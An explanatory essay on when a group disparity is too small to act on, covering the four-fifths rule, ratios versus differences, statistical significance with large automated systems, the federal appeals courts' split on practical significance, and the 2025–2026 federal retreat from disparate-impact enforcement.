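# When a Group Disparity Is Too Small to Act On: De Minimis Thresholds in Anti-Discrimination Law and Algorithmic Fairness

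## What does it mean to call a group disparity too small to matter?

Anti-discrimination law often depends on comparing how different groups fare under the same hiring test, lending rule or tenant screen. Researchers in algorithmic fairness, the part of computer science that studies whether automated decisions treat groups alike, make the same comparison. The basic measure in both fields is the selection rate, the share of a group's applicants who get the favourable outcome. Any difference in selection rates is a disparity, whatever its cause, and the rates nearly always differ. If 1,000 men and 1,000 women sit a test, and 980 men and 960 women pass, the women have done slightly worse, and someone has to decide whether that gap calls for a response.

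American judges have given conflicting answers. In *Frazier v. Garrison I.S.D.* (1993), a federal appeals court dismissed a difference of 4.5 percentage points as trivial in a case where 95% of applicants succeeded. In *Jones v. City of Boston* (2014), another appeals court accepted a one-point difference as enough to start a case. In *Disparate Statistics* (2017), Tobia contrasts the two decisions and asks whether an effect can be legally insignificant when everyone is confident it exists.

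The traditional ground for disregarding a small disparity is the maxim *de minimis non curat lex*, which means that the law does not concern itself with trifles. A de minimis threshold is a size below which law or ethics treats a difference as too trivial to act on. The phrase also appears in statistical guidance for judges. The Federal Judicial Center's manual on scientific evidence, which Tobia quotes, defines a practically significant effect as one whose magnitude "is not de minimis". A judge applying that definition still has to know which measure of magnitude to use and what should follow from the number.

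### Where a threshold can sit

Disparate impact is the US legal theory under which a neutral practice can be unlawful because of its unjustified effect on a protected group, even if nobody meant to discriminate. The Supreme Court introduced it in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), where an employer had required a high school education or a passing score on a general intelligence test. Both requirements disproportionately excluded Black workers and had little to do with performing the job. In 1991 Congress wrote the theory into Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the federal statute on employment discrimination.

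A plaintiff must first show that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact. The employer can then defend the practice as "job related" and "consistent with business necessity". If that defence succeeds, the plaintiff can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an alternative that meets its needs with less disparate impact.

Raghavan and Kim write in *Limitations of the “Four-Fifths Rule” and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness* that very few cases succeed by that last route. The route may matter more for software. They point to research on what computer scientists call model multiplicity, where many models can do the same task with about the same accuracy but differ in their decisions and disparities. One of these models may be a less discriminatory algorithm (LDA), one that serves the same business need as the current model with a smaller disparity.

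Title VII sets no numerical threshold for any of these steps, so anyone who wants to disregard small quantities has to supply one. A threshold at the start of the claim would set how large a disparity must be before the employer has to justify anything. Two others could apply when comparing the employer's practice with an alternative. A minimum improvement is the smallest reduction in disparity that makes an alternative count as less discriminatory. A performance tolerance is the largest loss of accuracy or profit at which the alternative still counts as meeting the business need.

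Suppose an employer's current screening model, called the baseline model, advances 50% of men and 44% of women and predicts job performance correctly 80% of the time. An engineer finds another model that advances 50% of men and 45% of women and is correct 79.7% of the time. The employer must decide whether a six-point gap is large enough to need a justification, whether a one-point reduction is enough of an improvement, and whether 0.3 points of accuracy is too much to give up. Answering one of these questions doesn't settle the other two, and using the threshold from one to answer another can lead to serious mistakes. For example, if the employer treats anything under five points as trivial for all three questions, the six-point gap needs a justification, but a model that cut it to two points would not count as an improvement because the reduction is only four points.

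Lawyers disagree about all three numbers. Tobia would set no minimum at the start of the claim, so any disparity that the evidence firmly supports should oblige the employer to justify the practice. Any reduction in the disparity should likewise be enough for an alternative practice to qualify. Tobia thinks size should matter in the employer's defence, where a test only weakly related to the job should not excuse a discriminatory effect.

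The strictest recent position on performance is in the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion from the Justice Department's in-house legal advisers. It allows no loss of performance. An alternative must be "equally effective", taking cost into account, and a plaintiff cannot rely on one whose cost or effectiveness is "reasonably debatable". The opinion requires only that the alternative have "less disparate impact", though it cites for comparison a redistricting case in which challengers had to offer a map with "significantly greater racial balance". Federal housing regulators used looser wording about performance in the rule reproduced in *Statistical Approaches for Assessing Disparate Impact in Fair Housing Cases* (2023). The plaintiff must prove that a less discriminatory practice "could" serve the defendant's interest,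 but the rule doesn't mention serving it equally well.

In the same 2026 opinion, the Office of Legal Counsel condemns as unconstitutional the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which federal agencies adopted in 1978. It objects partly that "virtually every employment practice has at least some adverse impact" on some protected group. If that is right, and a disparity of any size can start a claim, almost any employer could face one. The Justice Department's announcement links the opinion to an executive order that raises the same concern about presuming discrimination from "any differences in outcomes". This concern is a strong practical argument for a size threshold, but the Office did not include one in its corrections, which concern business necessity, causation and the proof of an alternative.

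The statute remains in force. The opinion lacks the force of law and employers can still face liability, as the law firm Crowell & Moring noted in *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026). The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, planned to rescind the 1978 guidelines, with a final rule projected for November 2026. Law360 reported in *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* that a proposal to rescind decades-old hiring guidelines had gone to the White House for review. Even after a rescission, private plaintiffs and state agencies could still bring disparate impact claims, according to the National Law Review's *The EEOC’s Regulatory Agenda* (2026).

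### Four measures of one gap

Setting a threshold requires a way to measure disparity, and a disparity that is small by one common measure may not be small by another. Here *a* is the comparison group's selection rate and *b* is the disadvantaged group's.

- The selection-rate difference is *a* − *b*, in percentage points.
- The adverse impact ratio is *b* ÷ *a*. Parity is 1, and lower is worse. The four-fifths rule, part of the 1978 guidelines, treats a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact.
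- The ratio of rejection rates is (1 − *b*) ÷ (1 − *a*). Parity is again 1, but here higher is worse.
- The standardised mean difference is for scores rather than yes-or-no outcomes. It is the gap between the two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores spread around the average.

In the test from the opening, taken by 2,000 people, 98% of the men and 96% of the women passed. The difference is 2 points and the adverse impact ratio is 0.98, very close to parity. But the same results give a ratio of rejection rates of 2, because 4% of the women failed and 2% of the men did.

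If 50% of men and 49% of women pass a test, the adverse impact ratio is again 0.98, but the ratio of rejection rates is 51 ÷ 50, or 1.02, which is far from a doubling. As pass rates approach 100%, the denominator (1 − *a*) shrinks towards zero, so a gap of a point or two becomes a large multiple of it.

*Statistical Approaches for Assessing Disparate Impact in Fair Housing Cases* warns that the 1.25 threshold used in housing cases is easily mistaken for the inverse of the four-fifths rule, since 1.25 is 1 ÷ 0.8. Housing cases usually compare rejection rates, and lawyers use 1.25 as a rule of thumb for a ratio that is too high. But the ratio of rejection rates is not the inverse of the adverse impact ratio, which compares selection rates. With selection rates of 90% and 72%, the adverse impact ratio is exactly 0.8, while the rejection rates are 10% and 28%, a ratio of 2.8.

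Ratios and differences can also rank disparities in opposite orders. *Statistical Approaches for Assessing Disparate Impact in Fair Housing Cases* describes a policy that harms 4% of a protected group and 1% of everyone else, for a ratio of 4 and a difference of 3 points. Another policy harms 88% and 80%. Its ratio is only 1.1, but the difference is 8 points, so the disparity accounts for far more people harmed. Raghavan and Kim give an example from hiring. An employer that hires 2% of white applicants and 1.5% of Black applicants has an adverse impact ratio of 0.75 and fails the four-fifths rule, with a gap of half a percentage point. An employer that hires 90% and 73% has a ratio of 0.81 and passes, with a gap of 17 points. Raghavan and Kim write that it is "not at all obvious" that the more selective employer is the greater threat to equal opportunity. Comparing rejection rates would reverse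 the result, with ratios of about 1.005 for the more selective employer and 2.7 for the other.

The standardised mean difference avoids this particular trouble, because it does not depend on where the pass mark falls. Suppose the two groups' scores follow bell curves of equal width whose averages lie 0.3 standard deviations apart. Moving the pass mark, and changing nothing else, gives these results:

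| Pass mark | Comparison group passing | Disadvantaged group passing | Difference | Adverse impact ratio | Ratio of rejection rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 98% | 96% | 2 points | 0.98 | 2.0 |
| Middling | 50% | 38% | 12 points | 0.76 | 1.24 |
| Strict | 2% | 0.9% | 1.1 points | 0.46 | 1.01 |

The choice of column changes which row looks worst, or at least which rows look acceptable. The standardised mean difference is 0.3 in every row, a smallish effect by the psychologist Jacob Cohen's convention, in which 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. It is also the measure furthest from what happens to applicants, who either get the job or don't, and how many get it depends on the pass mark.

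The right measure of a disparity can't be determined by statistics alone. Tobia writes that whether an effect is large or small is "fundamentally a conventional or normative judgment". One reasonable approach is to look at the outcome that matters most to the people affected. When nearly everyone passes, failing may carry a stigma or end a career, so the rejection rates deserve attention. Pass rates deserve attention when hardly anyone passes, because success is scarce. But a plaintiff and a defendant can each find a measure that favors their side, and the choice of measure can decide a case before anyone has argued about a threshold.

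If 95% was the pass rate of all applicants in *Frazier*, the better-off group's failure rate was at most 5%, and the other group's was 4.5 percentage points higher. The disadvantaged group therefore failed at least 1.9 times as often, whatever its share of the applicants. The judges compared the rates in percentage points, and a 4.5-point gap seemed small to them.

### Small, or merely uncertain

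A gap can also be too small to distinguish from chance. A disparity is statistically significant if chance would be unlikely to produce a gap that large when the groups are treated alike. Researchers usually judge this using the standard error, the typical amount by which chance shifts a measured gap. For two groups of *n* people each, with rates *a* and *b*, it is the square root of [*a*(1 − *a*) + *b*(1 − *b*)] ÷ *n*. By convention, a gap becomes significant at about two standard errors, because chance alone would produce one that large only about 5% of the time.

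For pass rates of 50% and 49%, the formula gives a standard error of 2.2 points with 1,000 people in each group, so the one-point gap is about 0.4 standard errors. A gap at least that large would occur by chance about two times in three. With 100,000 people in each group, the standard error falls to 0.22 points. The same gap is then about 4.5 standard errors, and one at least that large would occur by chance less than once in 100,000 tries.

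Even a tiny gap is statistically significant if the sample is large enough. With about 19,000 people per group, a one-point gap around 50% is significant, and with about 1.9 million, a tenth of a point is enough. A human recruiter will never review that many applicants, but a credit model or a résumé screener shared by many employers might process them. Because no real selection rule gives two groups exactly the same rate, almost any automated system will show a significant gap once its record is long enough. Raghavan and Kim accept that, with large amounts of data, a test will detect "small, idiosyncratic biases" that may not warrant legal action. They cite an article by the psychologists Rick Jacobs, Kevin Murphy and Jay Silva whose subtitle, "Being Big is Worse than Being Bad", states the complaint from the employer's side.

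Small samples mislead in the opposite direction. With 1,000 people per group in the example, the usual 95% confidence interval (the range of true gaps that fit the data reasonably well) runs from women ahead by 3.4 points to men ahead by 5.4. An employer could truthfully report "no significant difference" without having shown that the difference is small. With 100,000 per group, the interval runs from about 0.6 to 1.4 points, which is narrow enough to say with confidence that the gap is under two points, but also that it is above zero.

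A ratio taken alone has no protection against this kind of noise. Raghavan and Kim imagine two firms that each hire 30% of men and 20% of women, for an adverse impact ratio of 0.67. One had 100 applicants of each sex, the other had 10. If the smaller firm had hired one more woman and one fewer man, its ratio would have pointed to a disadvantage for men. (Even the larger firm's gap is only about 1.6 standard errors, so a court that insisted on two would find no significant disparity at either.)

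Significance is also less objective than it looks. Tobia gives the example of a drug test taken by 100 job candidates, where two standard methods, Fisher's exact test and the chi-squared test, give p-values of 4.9% and 7.9%. With a 5% cut-off, the disparity is significant under the first test but not the second. Significance also depends on the level of the pass rates, since a gap of a given size is easier to distinguish from chance near 0% or 100%. The two-point gap between 98% and 96% becomes significant with about 560 people per group, while one between 51% and 49% needs about 4,800.

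A disparity is practically significant if it is large enough to matter, whether or not chance can be ruled out. Ko, in *Big Enough To Matter*, asks whether "disparate impact" means any statistically significant disparity or only one that is also large enough to matter in practice. Tobia warns that judges use "practical significance" for two inquiries, one into magnitude (is the effect large?) and one into confidence (how strongly does the evidence support a real effect?). A judge who finds a disparity "not practically significant" because only ten people applied is doubting the evidence and has not decided whether the disparity is too small to matter.

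Tests of statistical significance used to screen out some trivial gaps by accident, because most employers had too few applicants for a tiny gap to be significant. They can't do this for a system that decides on millions of people, so anyone who wants the law to ignore trivial gaps needs a separate test of size. Tobia would reply that the law shouldn't screen out small effects at all. The effect of sample size doesn't refute that view; it shows only that significance tests are a poor way to screen them out.

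### Ratio tests as targets for models

Courts compare selection rates after an employer has made its decisions, while developers compare them in advance and often build the model to pass. Raghavan and Kim criticize this practice most sharply. In the procedure they describe, a vendor trains a hiring model, checks selection rates by group, removes the data fields that contribute to any significant difference, and retrains until the model passes. Computer scientists have automated this idea with training algorithms that search for the most accurate model whose adverse impact ratio is at least 0.8.

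Industrial psychologists have long checked their tests against the same ratio, but they also weigh how well a test predicts performance and what alternatives are available. An automated search fixes that trade-off in advance, and the ratio becomes a goal, though enforcement agencies meant it as a rough prompt for further scrutiny. The developer may know little about which alternatives the algorithm passed over and have little control over anything left unspecified, such as heavy reliance on where a candidate went to school.

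A bad model can meet the goal of equal selection rates, because those rates depend only on the model's predictions and on who belongs to which group, not on whether the predictions are correct. A model that picks people at random selects from each group at roughly the same rate, but it is useless. More worryingly, a model may select two groups at equal rates while being much less accurate for one of them.

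A developer can also pass the test by choosing a favourable cut-off. Most models produce a score, and the developer can set the cut-off where selection rates are nearly equal, although the ranking still favours one group. In the lenient row of the table above, for example, the adverse impact ratio is 0.98. If recruiters then work down the ranking from the top and stop after a few hires, applicants face something closer to the strict row, where the ratio is 0.46, and a test at the lenient cut-off would miss that disparity.

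The measured disparity also depends on whose selection rates are compared. Raghavan and Kim point out that a model passes such a test only on a particular dataset. A model that selects groups at equal rates in New York may not do so in Atlanta or Phoenix, or in New York a few years later. A firm that fears a bad result can add well-qualified members of the disadvantaged group to its test data. If the standard is statistical significance, it can test on fewer people. For some tools, it is hard even to say who the applicants are. When software searches a platform's profiles and recommends ten people to a recruiter, nobody has applied, and the ratio depends on whether the comparison includes everyone on the platform or only those in the right industry.

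Raghavan and Kim still want to compare selection rates, partly because the comparison doesn't depend on accuracy. Accuracy here means agreement with past records, which may be unfair. If managers have undervalued one group in performance reviews, a model that reproduces those reviews will look accurate, and only the selection rates will show a problem. Raghavan and Kim propose adding measures that a developer can compute before deploying a model, while records of actual outcomes are available. These are the model's overall accuracy, its accuracy within each group, and its calibration by group, meaning whether people from different groups who get the same score go on to do equally well.

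Of these objections, the dependence on data seems the most serious for judging whether a disparity is small, because better arithmetic cannot fix it. An adverse impact ratio of 0.98 on a vendor's test data is a prediction about future applicants. Raghavan and Kim therefore oppose giving a firm immunity from later claims because it passed an audit, since this would reward the firm for finding the dataset on which its disparity looks smallest.

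## Do American courts require a disparity to be large as well as statistically significant?

Some federal appeals courts require a disparity to be large as well as statistically significant and others don't, though their disagreement may be narrower than it looks. The Supreme Court has never settled the question. Judges don't have to follow the four-fifths rule, though employers and software developers often assume that it supplies the answer. Federal agencies wrote the rule to decide which employers to examine more closely.

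### What the four-fifths rule was for

The rule is one sentence in section 4D of the 1978 Uniform Guidelines. In the Code of Federal Regulations, as the EEOC (2024) maintains it, the section has five provisions:

- A selection rate "less than four-fifths" of the rate for the most often selected group "will generally be regarded" by enforcement agencies as evidence of adverse impact. A higher rate generally will not.
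- "Smaller differences in selection rate may nevertheless constitute adverse impact" if they are "significant in both statistical and practical terms". The same goes if the employer's actions have discouraged applicants disproportionately by race, sex or ethnic group.
- Larger differences may not count if they rest on small numbers and lack statistical significance, or if special recruiting has made the pool of minority or female candidates unusual.
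- If the results point to adverse impact but the numbers are "too small to be reliable", the agencies may consider results over a longer period, or results from similar use of the procedure elsewhere.
- If an employer has kept no records and employs fewer members of a group than the labour market would suggest, the agencies may infer adverse impact from the missing data.

The second provision requires practical significance without defining it. The agencies came closest to a definition in the EEOC's *Questions & Answers* on the guidelines. They imagined an employer that rejects anyone with an arrest record, a policy that would disqualify 10% of Hispanic people and 4% of non-Hispanic whites nationwide. The selection rates are 90% and 96%, so the adverse impact ratio is 0.94, well above the four-fifths threshold. The agencies would still find adverse impact, because the sample is large and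 they judge the gap by rejection rates, which are two and a half times as high for Hispanic applicants.

But the agencies also considered it generally inappropriate to act on a gap that a single different hire would reverse, unless the lower rate persisted long enough to form a pattern. In one of their examples, an employer hires 16 of 80 white applicants (20%) and 3 of 20 Black applicants (15%), a ratio of 0.75. If it had hired one more Black applicant in place of a white one, the Black selection rate would have been higher than the white rate.

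The agencies chose a ratio over a significance test because they wanted a measure that was easy to apply, and because even a large real difference will often fail a significance test when an employer selects few people. For employers making large numbers of selections, they recommended calculating significance even when the ratio was above 0.8. That advice would apply to a résumé screener that processes a million applications.

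The agencies also said, in their published questions and answers, that the guidelines do not permit up to 20% discrimination. They explained that the ratio only supports an initial inference and a request for more information. Their actual de minimis provision concerned the size of the group. Employers generally had to assess adverse impact only for groups that made up at least 2% of the local labour force or of the relevant workforce.

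Watkins and Chen (2024), in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, trace the 80% figure to California guidance from 1972 and could find no official justification for it. According to one account from the drafting, some participants wanted 70%, others wanted 90%, and they compromised on 80%. The drafters also needed something that state enforcement staff could use without doing statistics. By 1978 the EEOC had an estimated caseload of up to 80,000 investigations a year, so a quick way to sort them was useful.

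The agencies' policy on which employers to pursue doesn't determine which employers a worker can sue. The Supreme Court made this clear in *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), which involved another provision of the guidelines. Under that provision, the agencies usually don't act against individual steps of a hiring process if the process as a whole has no adverse impact. In *Teal*, about 54% of Black candidates and 80% of white candidates passed a written exam for promotion, but the state then promoted a larger share of the Black candidates than of the white candidates. Connecticut argued that this overall result was a complete defence. The Court disagreed and let candidates who had failed the exam challenge its use.

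Computer scientists nevertheless turned the four-fifths rule into a definition. Watkins and Chen trace its spread into widely used fairness software from a research paper in which a dataset "has disparate impact" if the ratio of favourable outcomes is 0.8 or less. They call this "epistemic trespassing", meaning that experts in one field pass judgment in another where they lack competence. The formula leaves out the rule's provisions on smaller differences and small numbers, as well as causation and the employer's defence. It also compares each group with a fixed majority group, while the agencies use whichever group does best.

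Watkins and Chen point out that failing the four-fifths rule is neither necessary nor sufficient for a court to find disparate impact. They add that the federal regulations on fair lending don't mention the rule in that context. It is therefore a mistake to report a ratio of 0.85 as proof of compliance or 0.75 as proof of a violation.

### Two or three standard deviations

Judges who look beyond the ratio usually ask whether chance could explain the gap. Their benchmark comes from two Supreme Court decisions of 1977.

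*Castaneda v. Partida* concerned grand juries in Hidalgo County, Texas. Mexican Americans made up 79.1% of the population but only 339 of the 870 people summoned over eleven years. If officials had drawn names at random, the expected number would have been 870 × 0.791, or about 688. The standard deviation of that count is the square root of 870 × 0.791 × 0.209, or about 12, so the shortfall of 349 people was about 29 standard deviations. In a footnote, the Court observed that with samples this large, a social scientist would doubt that the selection was random if the expected and actual numbers differed by more than "two or three standard deviations".

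The Court repeated the phrase in *Hazelwood School District v. United States*, a case about teacher hiring near St. Louis. Over two years, 15 of the district's 405 new teachers were Black. In the whole area, 15.4% of teachers were Black, which made the expected number 62 and the shortfall about 6.5 standard deviations. Without the city of St. Louis, 5.7% were Black, which made the expected number 23 and the shortfall about 1.7 standard deviations. Whether the disparity was significant depended on the choice of labour pool, and the Court sent the case back for the trial judge to decide which one to use.

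Lower courts carried this benchmark into disparate impact cases, although it fits them poorly. Both 1977 cases were about intentional discrimination, and the Court was asking whether officials had chosen at random or without regard to race. It had no reason to consider whether a real gap could be too small to matter, especially in *Castaneda*, where the gap was 40 percentage points. The range is also loose, since chance produces a gap of at least two standard deviations about 5% of the time and a gap of at least three about 0.3% of the time.

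### How the appeals courts divide

The United States has twelve regional appeals courts, called circuits, and each sets precedent for the trial courts in its area. According to Ko's count, which Tobia repeats, the First, Third and Tenth Circuits oppose requiring practical significance at the start of a claim. The Second, Fourth, Fifth, Sixth, Ninth and Eleventh endorse it. The Seventh, Eighth and District of Columbia Circuits have no clear precedent.

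*Jones v. City of Boston* is the leading case against a size requirement. The Boston police tested officers' hair for cocaine every year and fired those who tested positive and would not accept treatment. Over eight years, about 1.3% of tests on Black officers and cadets came back positive, compared with just under 0.3% of tests on white officers and cadets. Because nearly everyone passed, the adverse impact ratio, which compares pass rates, was about 0.99, even though Black officers were more than four times as likely to fail.

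The First Circuit held that the officers didn't have to show practical significance, because it considered the concept too imprecise for a legal test. It also reasoned that other parts of the law already discourage trivial claims, since a small gap is hard to prove without a large sample and an employer can still defend its practice.

The Third Circuit had taken a similar view in *Stagi v. National Railroad Passenger Corp.* (2010). Amtrak required unionised employees to spend a year in their current job before they could move into management, and women challenged the rule because it excluded them more often than men. The trial court ruled for Amtrak, but the Third Circuit revived the case and declined to make practical significance a separate requirement. Its opinion is unpublished, which limits its weight as precedent, but Ko also lists a published decision of the same court, *Meditz v.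 City of Newark* (2011).

By contrast, the Fifth Circuit has issued the clearest rulings that a disparity can be too small. In *Moore v. Southwestern Bell* (1979), it held that a gap of 7.1 percentage points between Black and white test takers could not start a claim. *Frazier*, also from the Fifth Circuit, involved a gap of 4.5 points.

*Waisome v. Port Authority* (1991) is harder to classify. In an exam for promotion to police sergeant, 455 of 508 white candidates passed (89.6%) and 50 of 64 Black candidates did (78.1%). The gap was 11.4 points, or 2.68 standard deviations, and the ratio was 0.87. The Second Circuit found that the pass rates did not establish a disparate impact, partly because the result would have lost its statistical significance if two more Black candidates had passed. (With two more passes the gap comes to 1.98 standard deviations, so the judges' arithmetic holds, just.)

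The judges said the finding lacked practical significance because it could easily change, even though an 11-point gap is not trivial. They let part of the case continue because scores on the written exam helped determine each candidate's place on the promotion list, and a candidate could pass the exam and still rank too low to be promoted.

| Case | Court | Gap in selection rates | Enough to start a claim? |
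|---|---|---|---|
| *Waisome* (1991) | Second Circuit | 11.4 points | Not on pass rates alone |
| *Moore* (1979) | Fifth Circuit | 7.1 points | No |
| *Frazier* (1993) | Fifth Circuit | 4.5 points | No |
| *Jones* (2014) | First Circuit | 1.0 point | Yes |

No single threshold in percentage points could produce these results, since the smallest gap succeeded and the largest failed. Sample size explains some of the difference, because Boston had eight years of annual tests on an entire police force, whereas the Port Authority had 64 Black candidates.

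The Sixth Circuit's place on the list is also doubtful. In *Isabel v. City of Memphis* (2005), the city had chosen the cut-off on a police promotion test so that the results would satisfy the four-fifths rule. The court still found a disparate impact, relying on statistical tests rather than requiring a large gap.

Tobia has similar doubts about the count. Some of the six courts said to endorse practical significance may only have been asking whether the statistics were good evidence of a real disparity. Tobia reads *Waisome* and the Fourth Circuit's *Brown v. Nucor* (2015) as taking a case-by-case approach rather than clearly requiring a gap of some minimum size. On this reading, the conflict is mostly between the Fifth Circuit and the First, and several other courts have never had to choose between their positions.

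### Whether size should matter at the start

Eissenstat (2016), in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Statistics*, argues for a size requirement because, without one, judges can choose between the four-fifths rule and a significance test based on the result they prefer. Eissenstat also expects *Jones* to be expensive for employers, who may have to search their hiring procedures for even tiny deviations.

The Supreme Court's language supports a size requirement less than it seems to. In *Watson v. Fort Worth Bank & Trust* (1988), Justice O'Connor wrote that disparities must be "sufficiently substantial that they raise such an inference of causation". This undercuts the argument for a size requirement, because she wanted disparities substantial enough to show that the practice caused them, and a one-point gap across thousands of drug tests can show that very well. *Hazelwood* referred to "gross statistical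 disparities", but that case was about intent, where a huge gap is strong evidence because an innocent explanation is hard to believe.

Eissenstat also argues that judges should defer more to the federal guidelines, which the First Circuit declined to follow on practical significance. I expect the guidelines would have led to the same result, or at least the agencies' own example gives no reason to think otherwise.

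The arrest-record example treats a rejection rate as practically significant when it is two and a half times as high, and in *Jones* the multiple was more than four. Eissenstat offers a 10% rule as a uniform measure of practical significance. Applied to selection rates, the rule would exclude both the arrest-record example and *Jones*, whether the 10% is measured in percentage points or as a ratio.

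Ko argues for statistical significance alone, because practical significance is too vague for judges to apply consistently. The Fifth Circuit's cases support this argument. A judge who knows that 4.5 and 7.1 points are too small still doesn't know whether 9 would be enough, or whether 4.5 points should count for more when nearly everyone passes. As a fallback, Ko proposes that courts presume any statistically significant disparity is actionable and let the employer prove otherwise. Judges would still need some way to measure size, but uncertainty about whether a disparity was large enough would count against the employer.

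Ko and the First Circuit both rely on significance tests, together with other legal doctrines, to protect employers from trivial claims. That was reasonable for a police department, but it is much less reassuring for software that screens millions of people. The First Circuit's argument that small gaps are hard to prove has weakened since 2014, so the employer's defence now has to defeat more of the trivial claims.

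Tobia thinks courts should filter claims by whether the employer can justify the barrier, not by the size of the disparity. In *Griggs* the Supreme Court objected to unnecessary barriers to employment, and a barrier can be unnecessary even if it keeps out only a few extra people. If the barrier is necessary, the employer can justify it and win.

The weak point in this argument is that winning can take an employer a lot of work and many years. The Office of Legal Counsel counts between 19 and 34 "essential" documentation requirements for a validation study, the research an employer does under the guidelines to show that a test is related to the job. The officers in *Jones* sued in 2005. In 2016, after eleven years of litigation over a one-point gap, the First Circuit agreed that the hair test was related to the job, but it sent the case back again to decide whether follow-up urine tests would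 have been a less discriminatory alternative. On the other hand, the officers maintained that the hair test produced false positives, and a false positive could end an officer's career.

Requiring a minimum disparity at the outset would have spared Boston the expense, but it would also have ended the case before anyone examined the test's accuracy. A sliding scale might work better, with a lighter burden of justification for smaller disparities. This idea has some basis in existing practice. The legal scholar Gail Heriot, whom the Office of Legal Counsel quotes, reads the guidelines as requiring a test's correlation with job performance to be strong enough to justify its disparate impact. On that reading, a small disparity needs less justification than a large one, and judges don't have to set a minimum size.

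### Intentional discrimination has no such threshold

The law is much less tolerant of small harms when an employer treats someone worse because of race or sex. In *Muldrow v. City of St. Louis* (2024), a police sergeant claimed that her department had transferred her because she was a woman. She kept her rank and pay but lost a regular weekday schedule, a take-home car and her status on an FBI task force. Lower courts had required the harm from a transfer to be significant. The Supreme Court held that she needed to show only "some harm" to the terms or conditions of her employment, because the statute contains no word like "significant".

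Plaintiffs can make the same textual argument about disparate impact, since Congress didn't set a minimum size there either. But *Muldrow* was about how badly one person was treated. In *Jones*, the harm to each dismissed officer was plainly serious, and only the difference in how often it fell on each group was small. A court could accept everything in *Muldrow* and still consider a one-point difference in frequency too small to require a justification.

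Title VII limits what an employer can do to remove a small gap. Since 1991 it has prohibited employers from adjusting test scores or using different cut-offs by race or sex, with no exception for small adjustments. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), New Haven threw out the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because white candidates had done better, and the Supreme Court held that this was discrimination. The city needed a strong basis in evidence for believing that it would lose a disparate impact case, and a significant statistical disparity was not enough. An employer may therefore have to justify a test that produces a trivial gap, but it can't discard the results just to remove the gap.

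### The federal retreat of 2025 and 2026

While the appeals courts disagreed about how large a disparity must be, the executive branch was abandoning disparate impact altogether. On 23 April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, "Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy", which directed agencies to stop relying on the theory in enforcement. Trump wrote in the order that disparate-impact liability "all but requires" businesses to consider race and engage in racial balancing (Knappenberger, 2026, *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional*).

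In December 2025 the Justice Department rescinded parts of its regulations under Title VI, the law against race discrimination in federally funded programmes, on the ground that Title VI prohibits only intentional discrimination.

The Office of Legal Counsel extended the campaign to employment in a June 2026 opinion. Its lawyers could not remove disparate impact from Title VII because Congress had written it into the statute, so they reinterpreted it as a way to "smoke out" hidden intentional discrimination. In their view, tests, background checks and similar requirements are presumed to be related to the job, and only a practice with no plausible connection to the job can create liability.

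Under the opinion, an employer with a plausible reason for a practice has a defence however large the disparity, unless the plaintiff can prove that an equally effective alternative exists. A size threshold, by contrast, excuses a small disparity even if the employer has no good reason for the practice. The opinion still allows statistics as evidence of intent, so a very large gap could hurt an employer in an intentional discrimination case.

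The opinion would also make the comparison between practices stricter. Under section 3B of the guidelines, an employer choosing between procedures that are "substantially equally valid" should use the one with less adverse impact, even if it is slightly less valid. The Office of Legal Counsel's standard, "equally effective," would not allow even a small loss of validity.

A group of former EEOC officials, including the former chairs Charlotte Burrows and Jenny Yang, published a rebuttal on 1 July. According to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026), they pointed out that the statute has referred to effects since 1964, when it prohibited practices that "deprive or tend to deprive" people of job opportunities. They also objected that the opinion relies on a concurrence in *Ricci* that Justice Scalia wrote alone. Finally, they were concerned about automated hiring, because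 they regard disparate impact law as one of the few reasons employers have to check whether a screening tool creates unjustified barriers. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) reports that employers were unsure whether to keep testing for disparities at all.

Other agencies moved in the same direction:

- **Education.** On 23 July 2026 the Education Department removed disparate impact provisions from its Title VI regulations, which it had applied most notably to school discipline. ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026) noted that the change took effect immediately and without public comment.
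- **Consumer protection.** Appel (2026), in *FTC pares back disparate impact*, reported a similar step by the Federal Trade Commission on 11 August.
- **Credit.** The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau changed its disparate impact regulations for lending, and fair housing groups sued over the changes in May, according to ABC News.
- **Criminal records.** In October the EEOC voted to rescind its 2012 guidance on applicants with arrest or conviction records, as Colvin (2026), in *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*, reported. Arrest records were the agencies' own example of a small gap that mattered.

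Disparate-impact claims are more secure in housing than under these regulations. In *Texas Department of Housing v. Inclusive Communities Project* (2015), the Supreme Court held that the Fair Housing Act allows them, and no agency can undo that by changing a rule. The Court also set limits, including a "robust causality requirement", and the Office of Legal Counsel applied several of them to employment.

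The Uniform Guidelines were still in force when the Office of Legal Counsel condemned them in June 2026. The "40-year-old guidance" that the EEOC withdrew later that month was a separate document on voluntary affirmative action. By early December there was no sign of a final rule to complete the rescission that Law360 reported. A repeal by the EEOC might also leave other agencies' versions in place, because several agencies adopted the guidelines together in 1978 and put them in their own regulations.

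Oddly, repeal could make small disparities harder for employers to defend. The four-fifths rule gives employers some comfort because agencies generally leave them alone if their ratio is above 0.8. Defenders of a size requirement also rely on the phrase "significant in both statistical and practical terms", which appears in the context of that rule. If the guidelines disappear, an employer with a ratio of 0.9 and a large applicant pool will have one less document to cite when a private plaintiff sues.

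### What plaintiffs can still use

Private plaintiffs can still sue under Title VII, and federal judges will decide how much weight the Office of Legal Counsel's opinion deserves. Since *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), judges must interpret statutes themselves, without deferring to an agency's reading. That weakens the case for following the administration's new interpretation as much as the case for following the 1978 guidelines.

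Some state laws go further than Title VII. An amendment to the Illinois Human Rights Act, effective January 2026, prohibits employers from using artificial intelligence that has the effect of discriminating against protected groups.

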